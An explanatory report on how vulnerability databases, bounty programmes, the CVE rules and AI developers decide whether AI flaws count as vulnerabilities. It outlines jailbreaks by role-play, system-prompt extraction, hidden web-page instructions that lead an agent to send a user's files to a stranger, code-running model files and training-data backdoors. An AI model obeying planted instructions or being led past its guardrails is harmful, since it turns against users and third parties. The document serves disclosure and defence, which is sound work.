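# How third-party databases, bounty programmes and coordinators decide what counts as an AI flaw

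## What the intermediaries do, and five findings to test them on

Several organisations that build no AI models keep public lists of flaws in other people's AI systems, pay the people who find them, or publish warnings about them. These organisations are intermediaries because they neither found the flaw nor made the product. "Flaw" is the broadest term in the field, covering anything an intermediary might accept as wrong with an AI system, from a bug that lets a stranger read files to a model that treats two equal applicants unequally. The narrower terms mostly come from computer security, where outsiders have long reported problems in other people's products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. This practice only partly fits AI systems. A developer may consider a behaviour normal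 when the finder considers it dangerous, and the intermediary then needs a rule for deciding between them.

### The basic terms, and one camera

Suppose the maker of a home security camera writes the same password into every unit's code, and owners cannot change it.

The mistake is a **weakness**, which MITRE's *New to CWE* defines as a condition in a software, hardware or service component that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. MITRE is an American non-profit, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of weakness. This one is number 798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", and the entry covers every product with the same mistake.

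A **vulnerability** is the particular case: this model of camera, running this version of its software, lets in anyone who knows the password. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Here the policy is that only the owner may watch. Once public, the problem would get its own identifier, separate from the CWE number, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

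The burglar searches the internet for cameras and tries the factory password on each. This method is an **attack technique**. It works on any product with the same mistake, so a catalogue can describe it without naming a specific camera.

**Harm** is damage to people, such as a stranger watching a family at home. It can happen without a vulnerability. For example, a landlord can install a secure camera and use it to spy on a tenant. A vulnerability can also exist in a product for years without hurting anyone.

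**Intended behaviour** is what the developer says the system should do, or accepts that it does. The camera should show its pictures to anyone who gives the right password. But the maker might reply that it included the shared password on purpose, for its repair staff. If that answer stands, the finder has described a feature and has only an opinion about its design. MITRE's rules for naming a weakness start with the intended behaviour and then move to the mistake. This is easy enough for a password check but harder for a chatbot, because nobody can list in advance every answer it should and should not give, even if its developer publishes pages of guidance on how it should behave.

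### How a report reaches the public

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) points out that vendors supply the fixes for vulnerabilities but aren't the only ones who find them. The finder and the vendor therefore have to deal with each other, and timing is the difficult part. If the finder of the camera password announces it before a fix exists, burglars can use it at once and owners can do little. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way to manage the time between discovery and fix.

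CERT/CC divides the process into six phases. Someone discovers the problem and reports it to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks whether the report is valid and ranks it against other reports. Then it prepares a patch or workaround, which the reporter may test. A public advisory follows, and finally the people who run the product install the fix. A coordinator can join at the reporting stage, for instance because the reporter lacks experience, many vendors share the problem, or the reporter and vendor disagree. The coordinator then checks the report alongside the vendor. Until the advisory appears, the parties commonly keep an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes.

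For AI, most of the trouble starts at the checking stage, when whoever receives a report decides whether it describes a vulnerability at all. Up to four parties may decide this separately (the vendor, a bounty programme, a coordinator and a body that issues identifiers), and they may reach different answers.

### What each outside body adds

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program supplies a CVE ID and a short public record for a vulnerability, so that a vendor, a customer and a journalist can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE runs the programme with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). That funding almost ended in April 2025, but CISA now says it will keep paying, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.

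MITRE shares the job of assigning numbers with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each of which has a stated scope. Microsoft and Red Hat, for example, number the vulnerabilities in their own products, according to CERT/CC's *What is CVE?*. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also list researchers, coordinators and bounty providers as kinds of organisation that can be CNAs. If a vendor is not a CNA, MITRE acts as the authority of last resort. It prefers the vendor to make the request, but it will take one from the finder if the vendor refuses or cannot be reached, provided the claim is new and valid under the programme's rules.

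The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, provides a fuller record. According to AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, its entries include reproducible details down to the specific model and dataset, so an engineer choosing an open-source model can look up its known problems before building on it. This is useful even if developers don't open their own models to AVID.

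MITRE's ATLAS catalogue sorts the ways someone can deliberately attack or exploit an AI model, and includes case studies. In the camera example, the equivalent of an AVID entry would describe this particular camera, while the equivalent in ATLAS would describe the technique of trying factory passwords.

Two of the intermediaries pay people who report flaws. 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) is Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, and it also coordinates disclosure. Protect AI, a security company, runs huntr, which pays for flaws in open-source AI software and in model files. A bug bounty gives finders a reason to report a problem instead of keeping it to themselves or selling it elsewhere. It also puts another judge between finder and developer. BSA, a software industry group, counts recognised bounty providers as coordinators because they work between the two sides and pass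 new findings to the vendor in private.

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, takes reports, checks them, brings the vendors together and publishes an advisory to warn the public. It is also a CNA, though it generally assigns CVE IDs only to vulnerabilities it coordinates itself.

### Guardrails, jailbreaks, injections and model files

A guardrail is training or a filter meant to stop a model from producing restricted content or taking restricted actions. In training, developers reward the model for refusing certain requests until it tends to refuse similar ones. A filter is a separate program that reads the model's input or output and blocks some of it. Either can fail. A jailbreak is user input that gets past a model's guardrails, and it requires no access to the developer's computers. For example, a user might put a request in a story or a cipher, and the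 model gives an answer it would have refused to a plain question.

Prompt injection exploits a different problem, which is that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside document as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. A sentence planted in an email or on a web page can therefore make the application follow whoever wrote it. Unlike a typical jailbreak, which gives the user what they want, a typical injection works against the user.

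A model file stores a trained model, which is mostly a long list of numbers set during training. Some file formats hold little else. Others, such as Python's pickle format, can also contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the file, so opening a model from a stranger can mean running that stranger's code.

### Five invented findings

- **(A) The drug recipe.** A user asks a chatbot to play a retired chemist in a novel. In character, it explains how to make an illegal drug, which it refuses to do when the user asks directly.
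- **(B) The hidden instructions.** A company's chatbot works from a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation and that users do not normally see. A user persuades the chatbot to print it. The prompt might contain advice on tone and nothing more, or it might contain a password to another system.
- **(C) The stolen files.** A user asks an AI agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger, and the agent does so.
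- **(D) The model that runs code.** Someone downloads a model file from a public site and opens it. Code inside the file runs on that person's computer.
- **(E) The names on the résumés.** An employer uses a model to rank job applicants. A tester submits résumés that are identical except for the applicant's name, and the model ranks some names above others.

The cases differ in who causes the bad result and who suffers it. In (A) and (B) the user causes it, and any damage falls on someone else, either whoever the drug reaches or the company whose instructions leaked. The user in (C) made an ordinary request and lost files to an outsider, which is the closest of the five to a classic data theft. (D) is nearly as familiar, except that the developer of the loading software may say that some formats have always worked this way. (E) has no attacker, because the tester only revealed what the model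 was already doing to applicants, who probably never learned that a model had ranked them.

### What depends on the label

Decisions about what counts as a flaw affect finders first. A bounty programme pays only for reports that its rules accept, no matter how serious the harm is or how long the problem took to find.

Many security tools rely on CVE IDs. Scanners compare the software on an organisation's machines with lists of known vulnerabilities, and both scanners and prioritisation tools take in CVE data automatically, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). NIST's *Vulnerabilities* states that the US National Vulnerability Database lists only vulnerabilities that have a CVE ID. A finding without one may be well known to researchers and still never appear in the tools that people use to decide what to patch.

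The ID does not guarantee attention, though. Since early 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs that database, has had a backlog of entries it has not analysed. NIST (2026) said it would move backlogged entries published before 1 March 2026 into a category named "Not Scheduled". They stay in the database, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST will not automatically add the severity scores and product data that security teams use to set priorities.

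Deadlines for fixes depend on the same identifiers. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that binds US civilian federal agencies, bases the time allowed on four questions: whether the affected machine is open to the public internet, whether the vulnerability's CVE ID is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives partial or total control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE ID, so an agency can't look them up for a finding without one.

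When the answers are the worst on all four counts, the agency has three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timetable, which the firm considered "bordering on unrealistic". FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, has made its own matching rules mandatory by the same date. Wiley Rein also noted that the guidance does not cover vulnerabilities that have no patch. That gap matters for AI because retraining a model to refuse one role-play does not ensure that it will refuse the next.

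How useful the label is also depends on where the system runs. If (A) happens on a chatbot that the developer hosts, the developer can change the model on its own servers and customers have nothing to install, so a scanner would add little. In (D), the loading software may be installed on thousands of machines whose owners don't know about the problem, and they mostly need tracking.

A developer may instead close the report as expected behaviour. It then owes no fix and probably pays nothing. If it also publishes nothing, as it may, other developers whose models have the same problem will learn of it only if the finder or an intermediary tells them.

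Accepting everything also causes problems. The CVE Program published more than 67,000 entries in the first eight and a half months of 2026 and was forecast to reach 96,000 by the end of the year. AI-assisted research accounts for much of the growth. Cian Heasley of the security firm Acumen Cyber told IT Pro that AI is "adding noise as well as signal", because it produces more reports that look credible and somebody has to check each one.

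## The developers' position: security flaws are one thing, model behaviour another

The companies that build AI models have their own rules for sorting reports, which mostly separate security flaws from behaviour problems. A security flaw lets somebody reach data or systems they have no right to, while a behaviour problem is something a model wrote or did that its developer didn't want. Developers want reports of both, but they usually direct them to different programmes.

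### OpenAI's CVE policy and its safety bounty

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a CNA for its own products, so it decides first whether a flaw in them gets a CVE ID. The rules OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November cover technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. Such a vulnerability could let someone read or alter what they shouldn't, or stop the product from working.

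The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or policy bypasses. OpenAI groups these as "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and encourages finders to report them through separate safety channels. Its use of the word "vulnerabilities" implies that it accepts these are problems, but it considers a CVE ID the wrong way to handle them.

The policy also excludes many ordinary security flaws. A vulnerability must be exploitable and important, which rules out misconfigurations and informational findings. OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs for software it distributes and not for problems on its own servers, so a bug that showed one ChatGPT user another user's conversations could be serious and still get no CVE ID. OpenAI doesn't say why it leaves out its servers, but the likely reason is that customers would have no fix to install. The same reason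 applies to most jailbreaks of a hosted chatbot, so excluding them looks less like special treatment for AI.

Four months later, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It pays for prompt injection when an attacker's text takes over another person's agent and makes the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. OpenAI will pay without first deciding whether the attack is a security vulnerability.

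Jailbreaks remain outside this programme as well, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI considers rewards case by case for flaws that fit none of its categories, if they create a direct path to user harm and can be fixed through "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that only makes the model swear or repeat what a search engine would find earns no reward. The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report submitted to the wrong programme may still reach the right team.

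### NVIDIA's argument for numbering the software around the model

OpenAI's policy gives few reasons. The chip maker NVIDIA defends a similar position more fully in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It starts from the point that a model is physically a file of weights (the numbers set during training) that does nothing until other software loads it. That software includes a framework, general-purpose code for loading and running models, and an application, which handles users, sessions and data. NVIDIA holds that the exploitable mistakes are in this surrounding code and that CVE IDs should be assigned there.

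It sorts the CVEs that people propose for models into three categories:

- **Application or framework vulnerabilities**, such as insecure session handling. The CVE ID belongs to the software with the mistake.
- **Supply chain issues**, such as weights that somebody has tampered with, a poisoned dataset or a compromised repository. NVIDIA would track these with supply chain security tools.
- **Statistical behaviours**, such as bias, memorised training data or susceptibility to hostile inputs. NVIDIA does not count these as vulnerabilities under the CVE definition and expects application designers to contain them.

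NVIDIA's argument relies on an analogy with blind SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a query. An attacker can type text that turns the query into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the administrator's password starts with a letter before M, and work out the answer from how the page responds. With enough questions, the attacker can work out the whole password. The database has answered every query correctly, and the mistake is in the website, which let a stranger write queries. NVIDIA argues that the model, like the database, turns inputs into outputs as designed, while the application around it fails to control access or detect malicious queries.

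Operators can defend well against some attacks without changing the model's weights. Someone who wants to copy a model can send it a huge number of queries and learn from the answers, especially if the service also returns the raw scores behind each word, but the operator can limit the queries and hide the scores. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way. A website can keep a visitor's text apart from the commands it sends to a database, but a chatbot has to pass the user's words to the model to get a reply. NVIDIA says the application should detect or bound hostile inputs, but how reliably any application can do so is disputed.

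NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding individual cases. The first is whether the model has failed its intended inference function (turning an input into an output) in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to that model, so that a CVE ID would help users identify and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

The question about failure depends heavily on the word "intended". If a model's intended function is to apply the weights that training produced, it can hardly ever fail. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests. If refusing is part of the function, a jailbreak is a failure, though perhaps not one that violates a security property. The question about uniqueness seems to me more important.

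People use a CVE ID to identify which product is affected and what to change, and they can do neither if every model has the same problem.

NVIDIA allows one exception. An attacker can add malicious samples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger, such as a mark that makes an image classifier mislabel any picture containing it. The damage is then in a particular weight file, which users can look for and replace. NVIDIA accepts that such a file may deserve a CVE ID, though it thinks checks on where data and models come from will often work better. It therefore concedes, in this narrow case, that the flaw can be in the weights themselves. On this reasoning, most other model behaviour does not qualify because nobody can identify one bad file and replace it with a good one.

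### Where Google, Microsoft and Anthropic draw the line

Google's early rules depended on who was harmed. Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It rejected jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session and sent them to a separate channel for content issues.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program, but press reports appear to disagree about its scope. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developer didn't want) as out of scope. Yet OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two prompt injections as examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door,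 and the other sends the attacker a summary of the victim's email.

This is probably because Google pays according to what an attack does. An injection that only changes what the model writes is a content issue, while one that unlocks a door is an attack on a person. SecurityWeek reported a base reward of up to $20,000 for finding an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that multipliers can raise a single payment to $30,000. Content issues go to the feedback tools inside each product.

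Microsoft makes the same distinction more openly. Microsoft (2023) extended its "bug bar", the scale on which it rates the severity of reported vulnerabilities, to cover AI. In its classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection by what it achieves:

| What the injection lets an attacker do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or use that user's privileges, with no action by the user | Critical |
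| Do the same, but only after the user clicks or otherwise takes part | Important |
| Influence what the model writes | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

Microsoft's scheme has no separate row for jailbreaks, but a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text would presumably be a content-related issue. The scheme's advantage is that Microsoft can judge each prompt injection by what it did, without deciding whether prompt injection in general is a vulnerability.

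Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the two kinds of report most sharply, though it also pays for some jailbreaks. Its security bounty covers infrastructure and code. The rules of 7 May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give an email address for reporting them. They do not mention prompt injection by name. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question. To qualify, the jailbreak must get past the company's filters and extract detailed, harmful biological information. Ordinary technical vulnerabilities have to go through the security bounty.

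Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak was $15,000 in an earlier round and $25,000 in a later one. Its maximum is higher than Google's top reward for taking over a victim's data. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* described a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability", and the company has since added a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and drafted a severity scale for them. So a developer can keep jailbreaks out of its security programme and still take them seriously.

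The separate programme affects what the public learns. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. But a bounty participant who found that a jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission to tell the competitor.

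### Why developers find jailbreaks hard to record

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes two practical problems with jailbreaks. They typically affect only the session of the user who performs them, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. There may also be an infinite number of them for any model, so fully preventing them may be infeasible, whereas a patch can permanently fix the flaw in the shop's website.

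The large number of jailbreaks also creates a problem for a bounty that pays only the first person to report a bug. If one finder asks the model to play a retired chemist and another asks it to play a chemistry teacher, Google has to decide whether it has received one jailbreak or two. Duplicates were already a growing burden, and Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts them at 15 times the 2023 level across its vulnerability reports.

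However, the lack of a clean fix doesn't by itself explain why a company would refuse to pay. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs fixing, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a feature Google wants to keep. Google still accepted reports of abuse risks under those rules, and looked for protections to stop people from exploiting them at scale.

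Versions are another difficulty. Software vulnerabilities usually affect identifiable releases, so a customer can check which one is installed. Google found that closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and that an issue can disappear and come back as the model's tuning changes. Even with everything held constant, a prompt may work only about once in a hundred tries, so a reviewer who fails to reproduce a report can't tell whether it is wrong or just needs more attempts. OpenAI's 50% threshold for agent hijacking is one way around this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) traces the difficulty of classifying, reporting and fixing AI vulnerabilities to their dependence on probabilistic systems. It still includes jailbreaks and bias in its list of attacks and risks, so flaws that are hard to classify need not be excluded.

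NVIDIA's remaining objection is that all models share the behaviour, so a CVE ID for one would only repeat that models are open to a known family of attacks. In the terms of the security camera example, this shared susceptibility is closer to a weakness or an attack technique than to a vulnerability in one product.

The last two objections are in some tension. A particular prompt may work on one model and fail on its closest relative, which makes it too specific to track, while susceptibility to jailbreaks in general is too widespread to track. A universal jailbreak falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic can define one, test it on a fixed set of questions and grade the answers, so at least some of the practical objections are weaker for it than for a single role-play prompt. They don't disappear, because the next universal jailbreak may need a different defence.

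### The five findings under these rules

No developer has ruled on the five invented findings, so what follows is inference from the published rules.

None of the public programmes would pay for the drug recipe (A). It is a jailbreak in the user's own session, which OpenAI and Google exclude and Microsoft would probably treat as a content issue. Anthropic would accept a report of it by email, but its jailbreak bounty covers universal techniques and biological threats, not a single role-play about an illegal drug.

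Developers differ on whether the contents of a leaked system prompt (B) matter. Microsoft puts prompt extraction out of scope whatever the prompt contains. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not intend to stop Claude from revealing them. Google's 2023 criteria accepted a leak only if the prompt held sensitive information, so a leaked password might have qualified, but not advice on tone. By NVIDIA's reasoning, a leaked password would be the fault of the company that deployed the chatbot, because it put a secret where the model could repeat it.

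The stolen files (C) are the case most likely to be accepted. OpenAI's safety bounty covers this attack if it works at least half the time, although a flaw in an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers would generally get no CVE ID. Google pays for data theft of this kind. Microsoft would rate it Critical or Important, depending on whether the user's request for a summary counts as taking part in the attack. Anthropic's response is harder to predict. It still welcomes security reports of ways around the permission prompt that Claude Code, its programming agent, shows before running a command, but it warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if a broader fix already in progress would cover it. An injection that relied on such a bypass could therefore go unpaid. Anthropic might see an injection that sent the files through a tool the user had already approved as a problem with the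 model's responses.

For the model file that runs code (D), NVIDIA places the fault in the unsafe format or the framework that loads it, and says any CVE ID belongs to the framework. That helps the finder only if the framework's maintainer accepts reports. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source reward programme after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainer might also reply that users accepted the risk. Anthropic gives a similar answer about a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. If other software then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible.

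The résumé rankings (E) fit none of the security programmes. Nobody broke in, nothing leaked, and NVIDIA classes bias as a statistical behaviour that falls outside the CVE definition. OpenAI's case-by-case route is also a poor match, because OpenAI looks for harm to users and a discrete remedy, and the applicants aren't the ones using the model. If an attacker had caused the same rankings by poisoning the training data, Microsoft would probably rate the flaw Critical, its level for poisoned models that make decisions affecting other people.

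## The CVE Program: a vulnerability violates a security policy

NVIDIA's argument against giving models CVE IDs depends on how the CVE Program defines a vulnerability, and OpenAI's policy uses the same terms. The definition is part of the rules that every CNA must follow, and only the programme's Board can approve changes to them. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules mention AI in only one clause and don't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, so applying the rules to either requires interpretation.

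### The definition and its unwritten policies

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts, separated by a semicolon. The first is an impact test, which requires a product to contain one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a policy test, which covers any set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules leave open whether a flaw must pass both tests or only one. A CNA that reads the policy test as a restatement of the impact test will accept fewer flaws than one that reads it as an alternative.

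A security policy is, roughly, a rule about who may do what with a system and its data. If the home camera's manual says that only the owner can watch, the policy is explicit. If the manual doesn't mention this, the policy is implicit, because buyers still expect that strangers can't watch. AI products rely heavily on unwritten policies. An agent's developer may never have written down that the agent should ignore instructions from the author of a web page it is summarising, but users assume that it should.

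The rules leave it to the CNA to judge what an unwritten policy contains. They are more specific about default settings, for which a CNA should consider the product's documentation, general knowledge and common uses. Those seem sensible places to look for an implicit policy too. A developer's promises can also matter. Physical attacks normally don't count as vulnerabilities, but they can if the product has a security feature that defends against them or a supported claim that it does. For example, a phone that erases its data after several failed logins has a vulnerability if a thief can get round the limit. AI developers make many claims about what their models will refuse, which might seem to make jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities.

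A jailbreak that gets a model to write drug recipes can violate the developer's explicit policy, but that policy may not be a security policy. It restricts what the model writes for an authorised user, and it protects people outside the system. Security policies usually govern access to data, for example by forbidding an agent to send a user's files to strangers. The CVE Program covers only "technical, cybersecurity" vulnerabilities, so a CNA has good grounds for treating the ban on recipes as a content policy and not assigning the jailbreak a CVE ID.

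The impact test is also awkward for developers when a model memorises training data, which NVIDIA classes as a statistical behaviour outside the CVE definition. Yet NVIDIA also explains that attackers can make a model regenerate training records by exploiting overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely. If those records were private, the attacker has exploited a weakness to read data they had no right to read. That looks like an ordinary loss of confidentiality, whether or not the cause is statistical.

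### Deciding whether a vulnerability exists

The CVE Program uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show how binding each requirement is. Most of the clauses on deciding whether a vulnerability exists use SHOULD, which makes them recommendations. Roots, the organisations that oversee groups of CNAs, can also add their own guidance for different industries and technologies. Two CNAs could therefore treat the same jailbreak differently without breaking the rules.

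Under clause 4.1.1, if a supplier (the CVE term for a vendor) determines that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. No equivalent clause covers a supplier's determination that its product has no vulnerability, and a finder who objects to one can use the programme's dispute procedure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied the word "vulnerability" to jailbreaks, but neither seems to have meant the capitalised term that the rules define, as set out above, so their usage does not appear to be a determination under clause 4.1.1.

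Clause 4.1.2 excludes anything without a security impact. The examples of a security impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available and "another violation of security policy". The clause rules out many complaints about chatbots, because a model that swears or invents a court case hasn't given an attacker access or made a system less available. It is less decisive for jailbreaks, because the third example requires the CNA to decide again whether a security policy was violated.

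Under clause 4.1.8, a CNA may treat a product as having a vulnerability if somebody has modified it to become malicious, for example through a backdoor or a supply chain compromise. A model with a hidden trigger, the one exception that NVIDIA allows, fits this fairly well. But a CNA must not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A backdoored copy of a well-known model could therefore receive an ID, while a file built from scratch to attack whoever opens it probably could not.

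A product can also become vulnerable without changing. Clause 4.1.13 allows for "sociotechnical and other changes over time", such as faster computers that make an old cryptographic algorithm unsafe, or growing disapproval of protocols that send data as plain text. Prompt injection could come to count as a vulnerability in the same way. A chatbot that followed stray instructions in text was mostly a nuisance when it could only write, but people may reasonably expect more of an agent that can send files. The clause would be harder to apply to biased output, because both of its examples concern protecting data.

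### Why a jailbreak can come out either way

Clause 4.1.6, the closest to guardrails, covers detection and exploit mitigation, meaning techniques that look for attacks or make them harder to carry out. Under this clause, the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. For example, malware authors keep altering their programs until a virus scanner fails to recognise them. Most buyers know a scanner will miss some malware, so a separate CVE ID for each miss would be of little use.

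A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot is much like a virus scanner. Google has acknowledged that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, which comes close to calling guardrails inherently imperfect. On this reading, most jailbreaks are ordinary misses, like viruses that a scanner fails to detect.

Under the clause, a bypass can still count if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or if someone made a specific mistake in implementing it. For example, if a filter checks only the first page of a long message, a user who puts the forbidden request on page two has found an implementation flaw, and the developer can't excuse it because all filters are imperfect. A universal jailbreak is harder to classify. One CNA might conclude that a filter that fails on every question is fundamentally ineffective, while another might consider it a decent filter with one gap.

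The comparison with virus scanners is also weaker for refusals that come from training. A model that declines to explain how to make a drug may be doing what its developer trained it to do, rather than detecting an attack or mitigating an exploit. If so, 4.1.6 doesn't apply, and the CNA has to decide whether the jailbreak violated an explicit or implicit security policy.

Under clause 4.4.3, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort in good faith should assign an ID, so that people can identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue even if nobody has settled what it is. If a consensus forms later, the CVE Program must consider whether to update its rules. Jailbreaks seem to be an example of such an issue, so a CNA that is unsure about one could assign it an ID under this clause.

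The two clauses don't strictly contradict each other, because 4.4.3 applies only to a CNA that remains undecided. A CNA that is confident in the comparison with virus scanners can reject a jailbreak without applying 4.4.3. The rules do not mention jailbreaks, so all of this is an interpretation of general wording. Exclusion seems the better reading for a single role-play jailbreak on a hosted chatbot, because the content-policy problem and the bypass clause both support it. The case for a CVE ID is stronger if the developer has made a specific claim that the guardrail will hold, or if breaking it gives access to data or tools.

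### Technology, fixes and repeated flaws

AI appears by name only in clause 4.2.3, a mandatory (MUST) clause that forbids a CNA from using the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report merely because the flaw is in an AI model.

OpenAI could reply that it excludes jailbreaks because of their effects, not because they involve AI. Its general practice of not assigning IDs to flaws on its own servers looks closer to breaching the clause, which also lists cloud services. The best defence is that customers have nothing to install, but a CNA should still disclose a vulnerability that could cause significant harm and assign it an ID, even when only the supplier needs to act. The CVE Program also has a tag for records in which every known affected product is a hosted service.

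CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. This weakens the objection that jailbreaks shouldn't receive IDs because retraining can never permanently prevent them.

The CVE rules also offer a partial answer to Google's difficulty with the retired chemist and the chemistry teacher. Clause 4.2.11 recommends separate IDs for vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently, and a CNA that is unsure whether two issues are independent should assign one ID. Nobody can be sure in advance whether retraining a model against one role-play will stop the other, so both would probably share an entry. A CNA that applied this reasoning broadly might give each model a single entry for all role-play jailbreaks. That would avoid thousands of records, but a customer would learn little from the entry.

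NVIDIA's objection that models share their flaws also carries less weight under these rules, because sharing affects the number of IDs but does not rule them out. Products that share vulnerable code get a single ID, while products with the same flaw in separate code should get one each. Another clause covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable implementation gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single ID covers them all if there isn't. For applications built on a language model, the count would depend on whether anyone can build such an application that resists prompt injection.

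### What changed in August 2026

The Board changed the bypass clause in the new version. The revision history calls the change a clarification, but doesn't give the old wording or a reason, or link the change to AI. The clause that names AI is probably older, because the history, which tracks only significant revisions, lists no change to it since version 4.0.0 of May 2024.

The Board also expanded its guidance on insecure default settings, a change that may matter more for AI products. CNAs should treat such defaults as vulnerabilities if they enable direct exploitation or lead to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. A CNA may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, and it should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes. An agent that could send files anywhere without asking by default might therefore qualify,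 but one that could do so only because its user had knowingly switched off the confirmation prompts would not. That exclusion resembles Anthropic's position on Claude Code.

The Board also now requires CNAs to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict its assignment or publication. A CNA that took reports only under a non-disclosure agreement, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, would give up its right to decide first whether to assign an ID. A vulnerability that stayed secret couldn't keep its ID anyway, because a CNA must reject an assigned ID if nobody publicly discloses the vulnerability.

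### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

The CVE Program has tried to write more specific guidance. Its AI Working Group grew out of a few extra meetings after a vulnerability conference, and in August 2024 Board members asked for a charter and a formal vote on it (CVE Program, 2024). By January 2025 the group was drafting a document to clarify the programme's position on AI. The programme planned to base its message to CNAs on that document once there was consensus.

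The group surveyed its members on when they would assign a CVE ID and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 22 January. The members had chosen to work on the question, so CNAs with less interest in AI would probably have agreed even less. The disagreement was partly about vocabulary, and the group began distinguishing terms such as "model", "system", "architecture" and "parameters". It published a blog post on 18 February and asked other AI groups and CNAs for comments, as the CVE Program noted the next day.

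The guidance became a "playbook", and in April the group planned to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal for AI tags on CVE records (CVE Program, 2025). The CVE Program reported on 28 May that a working draft was circulating, but on 25 June it still listed the first draft as due by 7 July. The group had meanwhile compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to share with the CWE AI Working Group, a separate body that looks for AI-related gaps in the list of weaknesses (CWE, *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*).

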